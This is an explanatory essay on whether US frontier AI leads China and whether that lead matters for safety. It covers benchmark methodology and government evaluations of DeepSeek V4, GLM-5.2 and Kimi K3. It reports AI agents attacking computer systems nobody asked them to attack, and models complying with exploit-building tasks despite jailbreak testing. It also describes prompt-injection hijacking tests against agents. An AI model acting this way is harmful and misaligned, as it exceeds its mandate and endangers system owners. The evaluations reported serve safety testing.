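# Frontier AI capability, national jurisdiction and the claim that AGI is near

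## The argument and its terms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and the American companies have so far been ahead. American officials and AI companies argue that this lead matters because the best models are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and because the country that builds it first will gain lasting power. In their view, the gap between American and Chinese models therefore affects safety as well as trade or prestige. The Chinese government rejects this reasoning, and a number of researchers outside China doubt at least one of its steps.

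Most of the positions came out within three days in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. On Sunday President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that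 fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily was more direct, saying that the American companies were trying to blunt China's advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

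Amodei and Trump both want America to keep its lead, but they disagree about slowing down. Trump sees the lead as a reason to press on, while Amodei argues that it makes slowing possible, because democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The Chinese government objects to treating AI development as a contest at all.

### Developers, chips and copying

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Some reports call xAI SpaceXAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups. The startups that matter most here are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

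The meaning of "frontier" depends on the comparison. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reported that one of Moonshot's models trailed the American leaders, but it also placed Chinese companies at a "domestic frontier" and at a "global open-weight model frontier" (CAISI, 2025). AGI is even less clearly defined. It has several rival definitions and, as Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported, no clear way to measure it. Some who base arguments on AGI being near avoid the term. Anthropic, for example, prefers "transformative AI" or "a country of geniuses in a data center".

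Compute is the processing power used to train models and run them for customers. Advanced chips are the main limit on it, which is why the United States restricts their sale to China. Distillation gets more out of limited compute. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where visible), and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies everywhere use the technique, and the dispute is over permission. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. Besides using distillation, a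 company in second place can buy last year's training data cheaply and copy methods that others have paid to prove.

### The six premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. American models lead Chinese ones by a measurable margin.
2. The margin bears on safety.
3. The leading models are close to AGI.
4. Whoever arrives first gains lasting power.
5. The rival is trying to arrive first.
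6. So keeping the lead is itself a safety measure.

The sixth is strictly a conclusion, but people also use it as a premise when they argue for chip controls or against domestic regulation.

The fullest single statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that is much more careful than the slogan about winning. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It reasons that more compute lets a company run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that AI systems that do research will speed up this cycle, so that an advantage in chips grows into a lasting advantage in AI. China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI, and its government wants to lead. Authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI might remove that dependence. Anthropic adds that if the two sides are nearly level,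 companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

Several of these steps are vaguer than they look. The "lead" in (1) could be in many things. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the American debate mixes model capability with talent, electricity, data, commercial success and adoption, so that Chinese strength in any of them counts as "catching up". Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American edge is in compute, not in a few months of research. Read narrowly, the lead is in the capability of the models themselves. CAISI (2026) put that gap at about eight months, though the figure is open to debate.

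"Lasting power" (4) also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Anthropic claims the weaker version, describing an ongoing contest over who shapes the rules and norms and warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it also makes coming second look less catastrophic.

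On the rival's intentions (5), DeepSeek has said that it aims to build AGI, but a company's ambition is weak evidence of a national programme. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing towards other kinds of progress, partly because Beijing's policy favours them.

### What depends on what

There are two routes to the conclusion, and they share little beyond the existence of a lead.

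The short route goes from the lead (1) and its bearing on safety (2) straight to the value of keeping it (6), without relying on AGI. The lead could still matter for safety even if AGI were fifty years away, no technological lead lasted, and nobody in Beijing cared who got there first. A model that can find flaws in software and chain them into a working attack would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If the second such model appears some months after the first, the owners of the software have those months to repair it.

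The long route depends on AGI and is more fragile, because it needs all three of those claims to be true. If AGI is near but confers no lasting power, a country that gets there second recovers. If it confers lasting power but is decades off, a gap of some months today hardly matters, because the lead may change hands many times before then. If China is aiming at something else, the United States may still want AGI for its own reasons, but it isn't in a race for it.

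The two routes give different answers to the question of how large a lead is enough. On the short route, a lead is useful for the time it gives for specific defences, and after some point further months add little. On the long route, the stake is permanent and a larger lead is always better. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead is enough and found no one with a clear answer. She quotes Amodei's wish to keep the lead "as large as possible", which is in tension with his reason for wanting one. He wants the lead to allow room for caution, but a country that must hold the largest possible lead can never give up any of it to be cautious. ChinaTalk's point about drafting eases this tension somewhat, because if Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones, they will also slow down when the American companies do.

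Both routes also assume that the leader will use its position carefully and stay in control of what it builds, which the list leaves out. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. The question is fair, since the agents whose attack helped to convince Amodei belonged to OpenAI, an American company at the frontier. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is also unconvinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he calls this a significant assumption that researchers should explore more closely.

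### When capability is a safety-relevant distinction

To say that the margin "bears on safety" is to make a claim that someone could test. Expected harm is the sum of the harms that a model might cause, each weighted by its probability. Call a difference in capability a safety-relevant distinction if, with all else equal, it changes the expected harm. In symbols, with H for harm, c for capability, s for safeguards, a for access to the weights and r for the rules on the developer, capability distinguishes model 1 from model 2 in this sense when

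E[H | c₁, s, a, r] ≠ E[H | c₂, s, a, r].

A measurable gap between two models meets this test only if it covers tasks on which some harm depends. One model may beat another at olympiad mathematics without being any more useful to a criminal. An average score across many subjects can hide a relevant gap or suggest one where none exists.

The inequality also doesn't settle whether greater capability raises or lowers expected harm. It may lower expected harm if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. If it raises expected harm, the more capable model is the more dangerous one, and by the first premise that model is American. A lag therefore can't by itself show that Chinese models are more dangerous. It implies only a delay, and 80,000 Hours tells its readers to expect whatever worries them about the best American models to arrive from China about six months later. Anyone who thinks Chinese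 models are worse in themselves must point to something besides capability, as Anthropic does when it cites tests of how often models refuse harmful requests, as well as the practice of releasing weights.

The test holds three other properties fixed, while a comparison by country lets all three vary at once. Capability is what the model can do, and CAISI's eight-month figure measures only that. The figure combines scores in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and doesn't include whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

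Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and add others around it, such as input and output filters and account monitoring. Two equally capable models can have very different safeguards.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever has them has the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off customers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it. Ding gives the harmless example of the American startup Perplexity, which offered its customers a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. People can remove safeguards in the same way, and the developer can't recall a model once others have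 downloaded it. Most of the leading Chinese developers have published their best models, though they need not, and Anthropic itself observes that they seem to be moving away from the practice.

Finally, Chinese and American developers work under different constraints. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding partly agrees. He notes that a Chinese regulation on reporting security vulnerabilities may require laboratories to share such findings with the government, but cites a study that found it unclear whom the regulation covers. American developers choose some of their constraints themselves. For instance, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments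 to require the same of other developers.

Jurisdiction directly affects which rules apply to a model, but only indirectly affects its capability, its safeguards and how it is released. A weaker model with open weights and poor safeguards could have a higher expected harm than a stronger one offered through a monitored service, whichever countries they came from.

### Absolute and relative capability

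Absolute capability is what a model can do, while relative capability is how it compares with other models, which can change overnight even if the model doesn't. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American developers had released newer models. Kimi K3 could still help an attacker as much as it could in July. Rankings also change when their compilers change their method, as Artificial Analysis did later in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

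Relative capability can matter to safety. When attackers and defenders both use AI, it matters which side has the better model. An old model becomes less dangerous once defenders have used a newer one to fix the flaws it could exploit, but falling in the rankings doesn't make it safer if those flaws remain.

Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, CAISI's remit covers the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, security flaws in foreign models, and the state of international competition in AI. NIST also describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI therefore has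 a part in maintaining the American lead it measures, which is a good reason to examine its methods closely.

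## The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the size of the US–China gap

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 1 May. Other estimates from 2026 range from no real gap to nine months. They differ mostly because they are based on different tasks and expressed in different units, though people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

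### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI tested cybersecurity with CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it had built from 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed programs. It tested software engineering with SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in public code, and PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The science benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed from olympiad and doctoral-level problems. ARC-AGI-2 tested abstract reasoning with puzzles, and the remaining three benchmarks came from mathematics competitions.

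Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the tasks. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
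| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. It trailed Opus by 14 to 17 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 by more than 30, on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. CAISI had found a similar split in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. That model nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.3 against 89.8), but scored much lower on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (40.0 against 73.5).

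V4's cyber score is less certain than its other scores because CAISI ran only part of the benchmark and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum reasoning effort. For the agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, CAISI gave every model the same harness and a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The budget was a million weighted tokens on PortBench and the cyber test, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Without such a limit, a model could score higher simply by working longer.

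### From answers to an ability score

To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from nothing more than a record of who answered what correctly. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

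p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it solves the task half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. CAISI estimated the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fitted its record of successes and failures. The record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, whereas V4 was tested on nine benchmarks. Unlike plain averaging, this method can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

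CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) That is very nearly the chess convention of 400 points for a tenfold change. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

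No row of the table shows a gap as wide as 50% against 93%, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves a third of the tasks in a benchmark 95% of the time, another third 50% of the time and the last third 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With odds 14 times as good, GPT-5.5 would solve the three groups about 99.6%, 93% and 42% of the time, for an average of 78%. The results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were close to these averages.

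The result depends on how much each test counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and divided each domain's share equally among its benchmarks. The cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 therefore each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 lagged most carry half the weight. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, those three would carry only a third, the mathematics contests would carry another third, and V4 would presumably come out closer to the leaders. CAISI's weighting is still more sensible, since few people would say that school and college mathematics contests matter three times as much as cybersecurity.

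A harder problem is that the statistical model assumes each system has a single ability. If a system beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics but falls well behind it on puzzles, the model can only give it a score somewhere in between. V4's 800 points are therefore an average over subjects where it nearly matched the leaders and subjects where it was far behind.

### From a score to eight months

CAISI converted the gap from points to months by checking when American models had reached V4's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

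The lag in months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If GPT-5 stood near 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between them, or nearly 60 a month. At half that speed, a 460-point gap would represent a lag of 16 months, and at twice that speed, four months. When American progress speeds up, a Chinese model can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same or even shrinks. At 60 points a month, CAISI's margin of error for V4 (28 points either way) equals only about half a month, so the choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more than chance does.

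Companies release models at intervals, which makes a lag in months hard to measure. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to do it. For example, the best American model might score 700 in January and its successor 900 in July, while a Chinese model reaches 800 in October. Counting from the American model just above gives a lag of three months, which is too short. Counting from the one just below gives nine, which is too long. A smooth line between the two American models passes 800 in April and gives six. Scaling01 prefers the smooth line, as does CAISI for its chart.

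Estimates by the research institute Epoch AI show that a gap in points corresponds only loosely to a gap in months. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at least half a year apart. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the gap at 7 points, or three months.

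Public release dates may also understate the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on its writer's personal estimate. The adjustment matters for judging which country's researchers are ahead, but much less for judging when a capability becomes available to the public.

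### The two-month gap in DeepSeek's own results

CAISI compared its own estimate of an eight-month gap with a two-month gap that it derived from DeepSeek's published scores. On those benchmarks, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, makes a more modest claim. It states that V4 falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and puts it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.

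DeepSeek and the American government were closer than the contrast of two months with eight suggests. They agreed that V4 trailed, and the top of DeepSeek's range was only two months below CAISI's figure. They differed mostly because of their choice of benchmarks, since the weakest results in CAISI's table came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

### Why percentages come out so small

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". According to Business Today, it put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, two months before CAISI reported an eight-month gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. Zhipu's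 release of GLM-5.2 was the main cause of the drop. Chen (2026) wrote in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* that the same model undermined a consensus among Western analysts that China was at least six months behind. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate had fallen to about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A small percentage difference in Elo ratings can correspond to a large difference in rank. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, calculates these ratings from the votes. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Kimi K3 was the highest-rated Chinese model with 1488. Kimi K3 was 2.6% behind the leader and ranked 22nd.

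The percentage is not meaningful, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added a thousand points to every rating, the gap would fall from 2.6% to 1.5% without any change in the models. The 39-point difference is meaningful, because it implies that voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage for many everyday uses, and someone choosing a chatbot could reasonably ignore it. But votes record which answer people like, and few voters can tell which model would be better at finding a flaw in an operating system.

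Percentages of a test score have a real zero, but they don't convert into time. A 3% shortfall might be a week's progress on a test where models are improving quickly, or a year's on one where they have stalled. Two careful groups can therefore seem to contradict each other. Stanford found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", while Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had been American. On Epoch's measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

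### Saturated tests and held-out tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer reveal differences in ability. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 scored 90%, a gap of only 6 percentage points, but V4 made 2.5 times as many mistakes. On the mathematics contests, both models scored so close to the maximum that the results can't show whether they are equally good or the contests are too easy to separate them.

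Compilers of rankings respond by replacing old tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest among the tests that the company has retired. Its newest index includes CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, and shows how changing a test can widen the gap between two models even if the models stay the same. CritPt had 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved at every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve all 30 dropped questions, they would score about 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

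Held-out tests address a different weakness, which is that a public benchmark's questions and answers can enter training data, by accident or by design. A model can then score well without being able to do similar work elsewhere. A natural suspicion is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to public benchmarks, and CAISI's two software tests look like good evidence for this. GPT-5.5 scored 3 points lower on the unpublished PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, while V4 scored 30 points lower.

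GPT-5.4 mini's score also fell, by 32 points, which undermines this reading. Its results on the other tests were almost the same as V4's, except that it did worse at mathematics. The simplest explanation is that PortBench is harder and exposes a weakness that V4 shares with smaller American models. Tuning may still have contributed, perhaps for both models, but the drop doesn't establish that DeepSeek did anything unusual.

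### How a gap of 3 points became 18

The Artificial Analysis index changed on 27 October 2026, between two reports in which the best Chinese model seemed to fall much further behind the best American one. On 26 October, 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported for the Korean newspaper ETNews that Kimi K3.1 Pro had come fourth in the world with 55 points, 3 behind the best American model. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the same model 18 points behind.

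| Date | Version | Best American model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | 4.3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46 | 12 |
| November 2026 | 5 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 | 18 |

Nine of the 15 extra points came from the new tests. Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three. For the first time, most of the index (60%) used private tasks or held-out answers. The other six points reflect real progress in the United States. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kimi's score rose by a point.

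There is little reason to think that Artificial Analysis redesigned the index to lower the ranking of Chinese models. When it introduced version 4.3 in September, it had already described that release as part of a planned move to version 5, and said it wanted less saturation and more private test sets to prevent gaming. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came first among all models on one of the tests that stayed, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. It did worst on two of the new or revised tests, scoring 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of scientific research tasks, and 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5 on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

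The 3 and the 12 are both valid, because they come from different sets of tasks, but version 5 is the better guide to work that is new to the models. Scores from different versions can't be compared. The older Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), and its successor scored only 47 in November because the test had become harder, not because the model was worse.

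The October results also show a gap that matters more for safety, between the leader and the best models that people could download. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both with 32 points. They were 26 points behind the leader and even behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a lesser Anthropic model.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

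The most common complaint is about who ran the evaluation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* uncharitably summarizes the evaluation as the US government finding that American models are best at tests only the US government can run. The commenter adds that small choices in agentic testing can tilt the result, and that a Chinese government evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

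The complaint applies to PortBench, a government test that outsiders can't inspect, although CAISI has promised to describe it in detail. It doesn't apply to the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, about the same as its 34-point gap on PortBench.

CAISI also reports that it committed to the suite in advance rather than picking benchmarks by their results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking, and the published table includes several tests on which V4 did well. However, outsiders have only CAISI's word that it committed in advance, and doing so doesn't rule out an initial preference for the kinds of task at which American models excel. Still, the five domains are ones that most evaluators would choose.

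CAISI might also have run V4 badly, since a wrong setting can easily weaken an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machines. To check for this, CAISI repeated the GPQA-Diamond test and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. That is good evidence that the model was working properly when it answered questions, but weaker evidence about the agentic tests, because GPQA involves no tools or harness. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that its instructions, harness and token budgets are the likely cause. Using the same harness for every model is a fair procedure, but it may suit some models better than others, and nobody has published a run of PortBench with a harness chosen by DeepSeek.

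The Decoder makes a better point about the trend. On CAISI's chart the gap between American and Chinese models widens, whereas the Artificial Analysis index of the time showed a roughly constant gap. The evidence for a widening gap is thin, since only a few Chinese models determine the slope of the Chinese line. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

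The size of the gap is better supported than its trend, mainly because of evidence from outside CAISI. DeepSeek conceded a gap of up to six months, and Epoch AI's long-run average is seven months. Artificial Analysis, which also ranks Chinese models highly when they do well, found a much wider gap once it moved to harder and more private tests, as CAISI had.

Those who report smaller gaps also have interests. The browser maker Mozilla estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy for open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months. He gave no measurement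 for either figure.

### Estimates up to the end of 2026

Mozilla based its figure on data from METR, a research nonprofit, on the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. By Mozilla's calculation, this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If closed models keep to that pace, a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If both rates held, open models would eventually catch up, but Mozilla's data end on 1 September, before the strongest American releases of the autumn.

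ChinaTalk's overview puts the lag at six to seven months, or eight to nine after allowing for models that American companies have not released. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that it could grow to nine months. That projection assumes that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. The November rankings are consistent with this, but nobody has yet converted their 18-point gap into months.

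The most defensible estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by about six to eight months in general capability in late 2026. The lag is shorter for mathematics and some coding tasks, and longer for unfamiliar problems. This supports the argument's first premise, that American models lead by a measurable margin. Qian observes that evaluations have put Chinese models behind throughout the past year. A lag of this size does not support claims that China is about to catch up or that it can no longer compete.

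The lag on dangerous tasks bears most directly on safety, and cybersecurity is the best measured of these tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in the summer that leading open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. This estimate covers only cyber tasks, although NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented it as a general lag. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a newer model, matched the scores closed models had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier.

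One cyber ranking, however, suggests a smaller gap. In October, 박 reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had come second among all models on Artificial Analysis' separate cyber index, with a success rate of 57%. If that result holds up on other tests, the owners of vulnerable software have less time than the four to seven months that the other estimates suggest. That period runs from when a closed model first shows a new attacking skill to when anyone with enough hardware can download a model that matches it.

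## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: less capable models with weaker safeguards

The case for an American lead assumes that a gap in capability matters for safety. Two evaluations from July 2026 help test this because they examined both capability and safeguards. CAISI evaluated Zhipu's (Z.ai's) GLM-5.2, then evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Both models were worse at cyberattacks than the best American models, but their safeguards didn't stop them from attempting attacks.

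### What GLM-5.2 could do and what it refused

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind the frontier overall, but only about four months behind in cybersecurity.

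A model's general ranking is a poor guide to a particular danger. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, slightly above Claude Mythos Preview's 95.0%. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns partial credit for each stage it reaches.

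CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards with 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Security researchers also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all such work would be little use to them. Developers of closed models can partly solve this by giving trusted organisations more access than the public, but Zhipu can't do that once it has released the weights.

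GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer therefore counts as a safeguard failure, even though it might be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

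GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. CAISI tried 31 public attacks in a simulated office, and none succeeded. It also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models. This kind of robustness protects a model's user from attackers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using the model to harm others.

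CAISI describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. It ran the model on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user would, and notes that Zhipu's online service might have produced different results.

### Kimi K3 in two attack tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. Between those dates, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

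The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI built. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks on which the model achieved code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

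On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome because it lets an attacker take control of the target. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this report, higher than the 21.4% CAISI published earlier in the month. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for the earlier score, so chance could explain the difference but probably doesn't, and the set-up may have changed. Comparing models within one report is safer than comparing them across the two.

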